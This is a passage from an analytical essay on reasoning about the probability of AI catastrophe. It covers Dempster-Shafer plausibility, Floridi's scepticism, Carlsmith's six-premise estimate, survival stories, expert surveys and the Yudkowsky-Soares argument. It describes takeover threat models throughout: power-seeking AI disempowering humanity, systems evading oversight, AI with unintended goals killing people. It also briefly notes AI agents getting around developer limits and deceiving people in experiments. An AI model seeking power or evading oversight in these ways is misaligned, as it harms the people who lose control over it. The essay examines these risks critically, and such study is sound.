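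Unlike the others, this test requires a comparison with rival explanations. It is also generous in one way, since the court accepts the plaintiff's facts as true and examines only what follows from them. In the running example, we would accept the worried side's facts, for instance that AI systems have deceived people in experiments and that rival companies are in a hurry. We would then ask whether these facts suggest a coming loss of control, or whether they fit just as well with a future in which engineers find and fix such faults.

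The Court was partly concerned about cost, because a complaint that goes forward can force the defendant into a vast search for documents. A plausible complaint is therefore one worth the expense of investigating. Some AI developers use the word similarly in their safety frameworks. It is still unclear how much the standard requires. Mohan (2013) notes that *Twombly* left significant uncertainty about its reach and how much it had changed the old rule.

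### Belief and plausibility as numbers

In Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, plausibility is a number from 0 to 1. The theory separates evidence for a claim from evidence against it. Suppose a stranger tells you that the bridge ahead is closed, and you think there is a 0.6 chance that she knows what she is talking about. Her report gives you a belief of 0.6 that the bridge is closed. It gives you a belief of 0 that the bridge is open, because if she doesn't know, her report isn't evidence either way. The remaining 0.4 stays uncommitted.

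The plausibility of a claim A is whatever the belief in its denial leaves over:

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

Let A be the running example, and suppose that an adviser's evidence gives 0.2 support to A and 0.3 to not-A, and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. Then

Bel(A) = 0.2
Pl(A) = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

The plausibility of not-A is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. The two plausibilities add up to 1.5 because the uncommitted half counts towards both.

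Only 0.2 of the evidence favours the claim, so a plausibility of 0.7 is not strong support. In this theory "plausible" means only that little evidence counts against a claim, which is much weaker than its ordinary meaning. Someone with no evidence has a belief of 0 in A and a belief of 0 in not-A, so for that person both have a plausibility of 1. If there is no evidence for or against Danaher's knee-scratchers, their future also has a plausibility of 1.

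Still, the pair of numbers has an advantage over a single probability, such as the 10% in the urn example, because the gap between 0.2 and 0.7 shows how much of the question the evidence leaves open.

Possibility theory, which Katzav uses, is closely related to Dempster–Shafer theory. Ha-Duong explains a degree of possibility as an upper limit on probability, so a possibility of 0.7 means a probability of at most 0.7. People often read Dempster–Shafer plausibility in the same way, with belief as the lower limit. But in possibility theory either A or not-A must have a degree of 1, so the adviser's 0.7 and 0.8 could not both be degrees of possibility. Possibility theory therefore cannot represent evidence that supports both a claim and its denial, as the evidence about AI often does.

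### Floridi's "utterly implausible"

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the philosopher of technology Floridi wrote that true AI "is not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". By true AI he meant machines that really think, like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as opposed to Siri on a phone. He disagreed with two groups. The "Singularitarians" believed that superintelligence was likely in the foreseeable future, that it might dominate humanity, and that people now alive had a duty to prevent this. The "AItheists", among them the philosopher John Searle, believed that computers could never think. Floridi was more scornful of the Singularitarians.

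One of his reasons was that logical possibility is easy to establish, since a claim only has to avoid contradiction. Someone who already feels unwell can say "I could be sick tomorrow", and someone else can say "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being". Both claims are logically possible, but only the first speaker has a reason to believe theirs. He thought conditional claims were also too easy to make. He agreed that people would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, and added that they would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse did.

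Singularitarians also cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Floridi answered with a joke from *The Economist*. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and more than 30 by 2014, so if the trend continues, turkeys will be as big as people in about 150 years. Growth that looks exponential at first often slows and then stops.

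His main reason was that scientists had no idea how to begin engineering true AI, not least because they understood so little about the brain and intelligence. He concluded that any concern about superintelligence was laughable, and he thought it irresponsible because it distracted from poverty, violence and environmental disasters.

Floridi was confident enough to offer a bet. He hates aubergine, and he promised to eat a plateful if any program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on the Turing test, before 16 July 2018. No program did, and the contest ended after 2019 with the gold medal still unclaimed. Then in 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which judges talked to a person and a program at the same time. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, the judges picked it as the human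 73% of the time. (The Loebner gold medal required more than this, so Floridi might have been safe for longer.)

Later progress has undermined the claim that nobody knew how to begin. By late 2026 general-purpose AI systems could hold long conversations, write working software and produce new mathematical proofs. Floridi had treated an understanding of intelligence as something engineers would need first, but they achieved these abilities without an explanation of the brain, by training large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text. They still can't fully explain why the results are as good as they are.

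Floridi can reply that none of this is true AI. In 2023 he described large language models as agents without intelligence, and on that view his 2015 verdict still stands. But then his conclusion about superintelligence no longer follows. A system is a superintelligence if it does intellectual work well enough, whether or not it does anything Floridi would call thinking. His essay described machines "no cleverer than a toaster" that were beating people at more and more tasks. If that went on long enough, there would be a superintelligence without any true AI, so the implausibility of HAL is no reason to laugh at the worry.

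His other confident claim, that no such system will escape human control, is untested because nobody has built one. AI agents have sometimes got around the limits their developers set, and so far the developers have been able to stop them. That is some evidence of a problem, but we can infer little from it about a system far more capable than the people in charge of it. Nobody has refuted the point about turkeys either. AI progress may well flatten out, but we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether this will happen before or after superintelligence.

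Floridi repeated his verdict the next year in *Should we be afraid of AI?* His new example of the state of the art was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew 16 hours later, after users had taught it to deny the Holocaust. In the same month, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, years before many experts expected. A reader who knew about both events had less reason to take Tay as typical of AI at the time.

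A verdict of "plausible" or "implausible" therefore needs a date, and it depends on which facts the speaker had in view. Hopster makes the date part of his definition because a remote possibility can become a near one as circumstances change, and vice versa. Someone who called conversational machines implausible in 2015 and plausible in 2026 could have been reasonable both times. But this is no reason to expect that what looks implausible now will look plausible later, since plausibility can also fall, as it did for horse-drawn buses.

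### A level of its own, or a vague probability?

Some writers think "plausible" is just an imprecise way of stating a probability. After reviewing the literature, Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022) conclude in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* that the word mixes a judgment of likelihood with a judgment of the knowledge behind it. They recommend stating the two separately, with a range for the likelihood. Someone who finds the running example plausible might then say "between 2% and 30%, on weak evidence", and on this view "plausible" would add nothing.

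An experiment gives them some support. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, showed 264 people diagrams of what drives British house prices and COVID-19 deaths, with current figures, and asked for a high and a low value at a future date. A third had to give "plausible" values, a third "probable" ones and a third "surprising" ones. For house prices, the average gap between high and low was about £91,000 with "plausible", £76,000 with "probable" and £193,000 with "surprising". For deaths, the answers to "plausible" and "probable" did not differ reliably.

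But the participants also rated how well eleven statements fitted the word they had been given. Among those given "plausible", ratings for "likely to happen" and "more likely to happen than not" formed one group, while ratings for a coherent chain of causes, a compelling story and the absence of anything to block the outcome formed another. So these people did distinguish a credible account from a high likelihood. The main task may have hidden the difference because it made everyone express the word as a number. The participants were also members of the public, and professional planners might have answered differently.

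Those who think that "plausible" is a level of its own can appeal to the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed judging a future by how much it would surprise us. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire draws on Shackle to support using plausibility instead of probability. An improbable event need not be surprising. Nobody is surprised to hear that ticket 4,312 has won a raffle, although its chance was one in 10,000. Likewise, each of Kahane's detailed scenarios is very unlikely to come true in every detail, yet none would astonish anyone. If "plausible" meant "at least 5% likely", no detailed scenario would be plausible.

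Defenders of the vague-probability view can answer that a planner who calls a scenario plausible means that the future may turn out roughly like this. That claim is broader than the detailed scenario and can be fairly probable. This is a good answer for scenarios, but it also shows how easily a judgment about a rough outline can be mistaken for a judgment about a detailed story. Vivid detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable.

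The better argument for a separate level is that a credible account and a probability rest on different evidence, and a person can have either without the other. An insurer can use the records of similar houses to estimate the chance that a house will burn down next year, without knowing how the fire would start. In the running example, one forecaster might give a probability of 10% because of how often bold predictions about technology have come true. Another might describe each step from today's systems to a loss of control but decline to give a number. A critic would have to ask which predictions the first forecaster counted, and would look for the weakest step in the second forecaster's account.

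## Putting a probability on an unprecedented event

When someone gives a 10% chance that people will lose control of a superintelligence by 2040, the figure can be read as a degree of belief. It then means that the speaker is as confident of the event as she would be of drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. The figure can't be a frequency, like the one-in-six chance of rolling a four, because nobody has built a superintelligence and there are no past cases to count.

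In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring degrees of belief by bets. Someone believes a claim to degree 0.1 if she thinks 10p is the fair price, whether she is buying or selling, for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. (Nobody could collect on human extinction, so in that case the bet only fixes what the number means.)

### Coherence and track record

A forecaster's probabilities have to be consistent with each other. Suppose she gives 10% to "people build superintelligence by 2040 and lose control of it", but only 7% to "people build superintelligence by 2040". If she bets at those odds, she will pay 10p for a ticket that pays £1 if the combined claim is true, and sell a £1 ticket on superintelligence alone for 7p, so she starts 3p down. If people build superintelligence and lose control of it, she collects £1 and pays out £1, and stays 3p down. If they build it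 and keep control, she pays out £1 and collects nothing. If nobody builds it, neither ticket pays, and she is still 3p down. For anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, there is a similar set of bets that guarantees a loss.

Coherence rules out very little, though. A forecaster can give the running example one chance in a million, or 99%, and be coherent as long as her other numbers agree. To choose between coherent forecasters, we have to look at how their earlier forecasts turned out. If someone is well calibrated, about a tenth of the events she calls 10% likely will happen. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made such checks possible for political forecasts by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) Harford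 notes that waiting is not a satisfactory way to check a forecast that everyone will die.

We can check the same forecaster on other questions, but testing small probabilities takes a great many questions. If she gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events that really have a 3% chance, then about one time in five, no more than one of them will happen and her record will look fine. A good record on elections and oil prices also may not carry over to AI in 2040. Harford sees some promise in forecasting smaller AI disasters, which people can observe and learn from, although this helps only if small disasters are a guide to large ones.

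### Carlsmith's six premises

One way to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event is to split it into steps and judge each separately. Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He examined the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The report concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones were true.

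| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
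| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's first premise is that it will become technically possible to build such systems at an acceptable price before 2070. He gave this a probability of 65%. If it is false, the other five premises don't apply, because they concern what people and machines would do once such systems could be built. He based the 65% mostly on his own forecast of AI progress, which the report doesn't defend, and invited readers to substitute theirs.

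He put a 20% chance on the incentives being weak because collections of specialised programs might do the work just as well as systems that plan. He doubted premise 4 because he expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond. He put premise 5 at 40% because a disaster could be very costly without ending human control, and a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina did.

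Carlsmith had limited confidence in the total. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high probabilities for the premises, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that have the same outcome but don't satisfy all six premises. He also noted that he mostly discussed the subject with people who shared his worry.

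These figures predate ChatGPT. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, without new values for the premises, and the report has no later estimate. If he had become certain of the first premise and left the others unchanged, the product would have been 7.9%, or a little under 10% with the extra points, so he must have become more pessimistic about something besides whether people could build the systems.

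### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, begin at the other end. They ask how humanity might survive, and treat destruction as what remains if every way fails. They describe four main ways:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
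- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- Oversight: some systems have the goal of destroying us, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins. Humanity survives at the first head and is destroyed only if all four land tails, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier ways have failed. Someone who gives each way a 50% chance of working gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The probability of destruction is 66% if each way has a 10% chance of working, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. They think each way faces serious difficulties, so the 90% estimate is too confident. They point out that even a reader who is 80% sure of a plateau needs at least 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to keep the risk at 5% or less.

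Their definition of doom includes a near-total collapse of the population and a loss of human autonomy, and they look ahead a few thousand years. Their 5% therefore estimates something different from Carlsmith's 5% by 2070. A sceptic can't dismiss their estimate by expecting progress to stall for fifty years, because a technical plateau would have to last for millennia to prevent doom over that period.

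They also say that starting from survival puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must now explain how we will survive. That is a change in who has to speak, and by itself it can't change the probability. Suppose catastrophe needs six things to happen, each with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before:

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

Each step can also be described as a way to survive, with a 0.2 chance of working. Catastrophe happens if all six fail, and the probability of that is still 0.26. A forecaster who gives consistent answers gets the same probability under either description.

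The answer changes if survival is the outcome that needs everything to go right. Suppose survival has six requirements, each with a probability of 0.8, including that developers find a method of control, that it works on systems more capable than any they have tested, and that their rivals adopt it. The probability of survival is then 0.26, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.74. The two forecasters both use 0.8 six times, but they disagree about whether a single success is enough to prevent catastrophe or a single failure is enough to cause it.

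Real cases probably mix alternatives with conditions that must all hold. Any one of the four ways in the survival stories is enough for survival, but oversight requires people both to detect a dangerous system and to disable it, and to keep doing so. If oversight had a 99.9% chance of holding in any given year, independently of other years, it would have only a 37% chance of holding for a thousand years.

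People are also not perfectly consistent, so wording can matter in practice. Someone unsure whether each of the four ways has a 40% or a 60% chance of working gets 13% for destruction with the lower figure and 2.6% with the higher. A hesitation that would hardly matter for one step changes the total fivefold. Cappelen and colleagues notice the same effect in their extreme cases, where the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (They call this a difference in the chance of survival, which is a slip. The chances of survival are 34% and 99.99%, a factor of about three.)

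### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades and expects catastrophe, thinks that chains like Carlsmith's mislead people. He calls the mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". Someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a middling probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the event is very unlikely. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage, or roughly 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. One result can't refute a 2% forecast, but it is a reason to examine how Silver calculated it.

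Carlsmith discusses the objection and sets out several ways a chain of premises can go wrong. For example, people may fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. A candidate who has survived four stages is plainly more popular than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than people would have guessed then. Likewise, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, people are probably worse at correcting such failures than we now hope, so premise 5 should get a higher probability than it would in isolation.

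People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. A forecaster who never gives a premise more than 90% can give three premises together at most 73%, six at most 53%, and twelve at most 28%, even if every premise is true. The conclusion can still be true when some premise is false, so the product of the premises' probabilities is only a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion. Carlsmith accepts that this applies to his own figure.

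His reply is that some events really do depend on many conditions, and that an argument with few premises may just leave those conditions unstated. A bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. Someone who forecasts the conclusion directly still has to account for every step, even if the steps aren't written down. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it as a claim that things will go well. He did not think this proved much, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better check would be to give the short version to people who had never seen the long one.

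Yudkowsky's objection is a sound warning about low estimates of risk, and it applies equally to arguments for high ones. Someone who lists six requirements for survival and multiplies their probabilities can underestimate the chance of survival in all the same ways. The remedy in both cases is to check whether each later probability assumes that the earlier steps have occurred.

### Forecasts in 2026

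The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its 2026 panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
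|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert also gave a 15% probability to a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' figures without a scenario were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

AI Impacts instead asked researchers how likely it is that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the 2023 round, 1,321 people gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The group asked the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median doubled to 10% but the mean rose only to 18%, from 1,489 answers,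 according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. About a tenth of the people contacted responded. The mean is far above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, apparently from the same survey, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

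The panel's 2% and the researchers' 10% are answers to different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that forecasters are five times less worried. The researchers' question has no deadline, and neither event contains the other. Extinction is much worse than the death of a tenth of humanity, so on its own it should get a lower probability. Disempowerment needn't kill anyone, so a person could find it much more likely than mass death. The researchers also answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

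A lower threshold for catastrophe can greatly raise the estimated probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business went on as usual. The survey counted a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, while the panel's threshold is more than 800 million deaths.

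Estimates also depend on who is asked. At a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts question before the discussion, and their mean answer was 50.5%. Many of them had presumably come because they were already worried.

Individual estimates have attracted more attention than any survey. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has said roughly 50%, but *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he named no time horizon in the interview. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes a 25% estimate of human extinction to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,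 but Amodei's 2025 estimate was a 25% chance of things going really, really badly, which could include outcomes far short of extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also publishes forecasts from a group of leading language models. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Their 10% estimate matches the researchers' latest median, but the models learned from text that includes many human estimates, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

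### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters of AI do have a record on questions with shorter deadlines. The AI Impacts survey began in 2016 and was repeated in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. In 2016 the researchers' median forecast was that AI would write high-school essays as well as people by 2026. By 2023 chatbots were writing essays that earned good marks.

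In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of hard competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. The forecasters expected the best system to solve about 13%, but one solved 50%. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

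Those mistaken forecasts all underestimated what AI could do on tests, but forecasts about jobs have often overestimated how fast it would change them. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and in many places they are short of them. The recent underestimates of AI's test performance therefore don't establish a general rule about how fast the world changes.

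AI researchers have sharply revised their long-range forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. According to the survey, as quoted by IFLScience, they expected human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner than a similar group had fourteen months earlier, depending on how the question was phrased. The revision doesn't show that the new dates are right, but it does show that the old ones were unreliable. Phrasing alone made an even bigger difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median dates for machines that can do people's work and for the full automation of labour were more than 69 years apart. The two phrases differ slightly in meaning, but few people would expect a gap of that size.

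This record is mostly relevant to Carlsmith's first premise, and gives some reason to assign that premise a higher probability. Nobody has much of a record on premises 3 to 5, which concern whether advanced systems will seek power and whether people can stop them.

### Should such numbers guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not rely on these estimates. They republished it with a new introduction as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), saying that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They argue that people who hear a number assume a tested method produced it, and that no such method exists for extinction from AI. They do not oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

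A forecaster can try to convince a doubter as insurers do, with a reference class, which is a group of similar past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor say that extinction from AI has no useful reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

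A forecaster could instead calculate the risk from a theory. This works for asteroids because physics and the record of past impacts together give a usable estimate. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI development, which leaves personal judgment. One objection to basing policy on that judgment is that a democratic government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, for example by forbidding companies to release AI models openly. On this view, a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 10% does not justify the restriction to someone who feels that it is 0.1%.

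They are right that putting a number on a risk doesn't make the estimate trustworthy. Carlsmith's 5% is only as good as his reasons for the premises, and he says much the same. But the point about legitimacy also applies to inaction. Letting companies build superintelligence exposes people to a risk, and the belief that this risk is negligible is just as controversial as the belief that it is 10%. If a government may not act on beliefs that reasonable people reject, it seems to need a further reason to treat inaction as neutral.

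Karl Popper made a more general objection to forecasts of history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. If we could say today exactly what someone will discover in 2040, we would have discovered it already. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

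The running example depends heavily on future discoveries, and Popper argued that no one can predict their content. But an engineer in 1990 could expect faster chips by 2000 without knowing how to make them, and Popper himself allowed predictions of what will happen under given conditions. His argument is a good reason to distrust a detailed story about superintelligence in 2040, but it supports a wide range of probabilities more than a low probability. It also weakens optimistic forecasts, since no one can predict that researchers will discover how to control such a system in time.

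### The number implied by a decision

The usual reply to people who refuse to give a number is that their decisions imply one. Carlsmith says that our actions often express "bets" about the future even if we make no explicit forecast. Suppose a government can spend £1 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent a £500 billion disaster. If it decides by multiplying each loss by its probability, and it refuses to pay, it is acting as though the disaster has less than a 0.2% chance of happening, even if it never states that figure.

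This reply establishes less than it may seem to, because the refusal implies only that the probability is below 0.2%. It doesn't imply even that if the government doubts that the measure would work or decides by some other rule. The multiplying rule is especially questionable when the probability is very small and the harm very large. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that every policy is a bet and still deny that a forecaster's number improves the bet.

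However, a decision may not need a precise probability if the estimates fall on the same side of the implied threshold. A commenter under Hanania's article says that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. Both are far above the example's 0.2% threshold, so both forecasters would pay. Their disagreement would matter for a measure that cost £50 billion, where the threshold is 10%.

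Most of these estimates already include a guess about what governments will do, which is a harder problem for policy. Another commenter there suspects some of the low estimates assume governments will ban or seriously restrict the technology. If so, an official who takes a 2% estimate as a reason not to regulate has misunderstood it, since the forecaster gave that figure only because she expected regulation. High estimates can also be conditional. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% chance of human extinction within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

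Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular strategy may be the more useful figure for choosing a strategy. The survey of 24 risks comes close to providing such figures. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only five when they assumed practical countermeasures were in place. These two estimates are more useful to an official than a single P(doom), provided that the experts are right about what the countermeasures would achieve.

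## When a forecast may be called certain

Many people in the AI debate say that something will happen, or that it can't, without giving a probability. They may mean only that they feel sure, that their evidence rules out every alternative, or that they are sure enough to stop checking and act.

Philosophers distinguish psychological, epistemic and moral certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) uses "psychological certainty" for being supremely convinced, whatever the reason. Moon's *Certainty* gives the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence for it. Epistemic certainty depends on the evidence. Klein's *Certainty* (1998) defines a claim as certain for someone who is fully warranted in believing it and has no legitimate grounds to doubt it. Descartes described moral certainty, which has no special connection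 with morals, as certainty "sufficient to regulate our behaviour". It covers things we never normally doubt, although we know they could be false, such as that a bridge will hold when we drive onto it.

Feeling sure is a poor guide to being right. Slate Star Codex describes an experiment in which people estimated how many numbers were in the Boston phone book. They had to give a range they were 98% sure contained the correct number, and 40% of the ranges did not contain it.

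### "Will", "inevitable", "only a matter of time" and "impossible"

"Will" can express moral certainty about a technology that is nearly finished. For example, a company that has filled its warehouses with a new phone will release it. Nobody can be that certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2040, because the evidence doesn't rule out a ban, a war or an unnoticed technical obstacle.

Calling an outcome "inevitable" is a stronger claim than saying it "will" happen, because it means that nobody could prevent it. A person can be sure that companies will build superintelligence and still think that governments could stop them. It is hard to see what evidence could show that a machine is inevitable when people must fund it and governments can forbid it.

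The claim that a technology is "only a matter of time" sets no deadline, so no delay can refute it. *The basic argument for AI safety* makes this claim about superintelligence, based partly on the view that we shouldn't expect society to block it by default. If the chance of someone building superintelligence is 1% every year, the total chance is 63% over a century and more than 99.99% over a thousand years. But if the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. Someone who says "only a matter of time" therefore needs a reason to think the yearly chance won't dwindle, as it might if bans harden or researchers run out of ideas.

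A forecast that something is impossible sometimes has the best claim to certainty. Every design for a perpetual motion machine can be ruled out because it would violate the conservation of energy. Koçak and colleagues record Yampolskiy comparing permanent control of superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine". He has other arguments that such control is impossible, but the comparison does not make his conclusion as certain as the impossibility of perpetual motion, because nobody has found a law of nature that rules out every method of control.

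A conditional claim can be certain even when its outcome is not, because the condition may never be met. For example, anyone who jumps from an airliner without a parachute will almost surely die, but very few people do this.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think the end is predictable

The best-known recent claim of this kind is the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes them as believing that research will inevitably produce such machines and that the machines will inevitably kill everyone. Steven Adler's review of the book suggests that the first part of this description is mistaken. Adler, a former safety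 researcher at OpenAI, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, what method will produce it or what steps it would take to kill people.

They class those questions as "hard calls" because small changes in the world could change the answers. They think that what happens to everyone if somebody builds superintelligence soon is "an easy call", given enough background knowledge and careful reasoning. An ice cube in a cup of water will melt, even though nobody can follow the individual molecules. The chess program Stockfish will beat an ordinary player with moves nobody can foresee. Pinball also combines hard and easy predictions. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* explains that after 12 bounces, an atom-sized uncertainty in the ball's position grows to the size of the disks it hits. Players still know that the ball will eventually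 go down the drain.

Adler sets out their reasoning in three steps:

1. Developers train an AI system by adjusting trillions of numbers until it behaves well. They can't write its goals in directly, so a superintelligence will end up with goals they didn't intend. (Evolution favoured people who ate nutrient-dense food, and their descendants like ice cream, though nobody would have predicted that they would want it cold.)
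2. It will achieve those goals best without people, who use up resources it needs and might build a rival.
3. It will be capable enough to kill everyone, whatever precautions they have taken.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers will get only one try, because developers can test their methods only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do it. They don't think the problem is insoluble, and they want people to build superintelligence once someone has learned how to direct its goals.

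The comparison is weak because we know about ice from thermodynamics and from watching it melt countless times, and about Stockfish from its games, but nobody has watched a superintelligence reach any outcome. The forecast therefore depends entirely on the three steps. To be 95% sure of the conclusion on that basis, a reader has to be more than 98% sure of each step on average, given the ones before. *Book Review*, a post on LessWrong, calls the outcome "highly overdetermined", which would mean that it could still come about by other routes if one were blocked, and that would be a good reason not to rely on multiplying. But the routes share a premise, and most of them would be blocked together if developers managed to give a superintelligence the goals they intend.

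### The objections and the replies

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, and gives 1% to 40% as an example. In the discussion of *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he asks how anyone can be so confident that present work is insufficient, when it could include help from AI systems about as capable as people and extra time gained by keeping those systems under control. Another commenter asks how anyone could be confident that the work would be enough. Neither side has shown that such confidence is justified, and someone who is sure of neither outcome should choose a probability somewhere in the middle.

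Rob Bensinger, who works at Soares's institute and wrote the reply, also argued that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that everything will go right, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered, correctly, that the book does not argue for a 10% chance. Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research made the same complaint. He thinks that much weaker claims would be enough to guide decisions, but that Yudkowsky and Soares chose to emphasise a strong one and failed to justify it.

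Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained that the book's premises aren't fully explained. She later restated her main objection under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, saying that the story only makes sense if the first dangerous system is radically different from the ones before it. If AI improves in small steps, the success of a safety method on one system is evidence about how it will do on the next. The authors deny that they need such a jump. Adler, though torn, gives a version of their answer, that a scheme for catching failures early must itself work the first time it matters. That is correct, but a scheme that has worked on a long series of slightly weaker systems has much more evidence behind it than an untested one. How much more depends on the size of the last step, which nobody knows.

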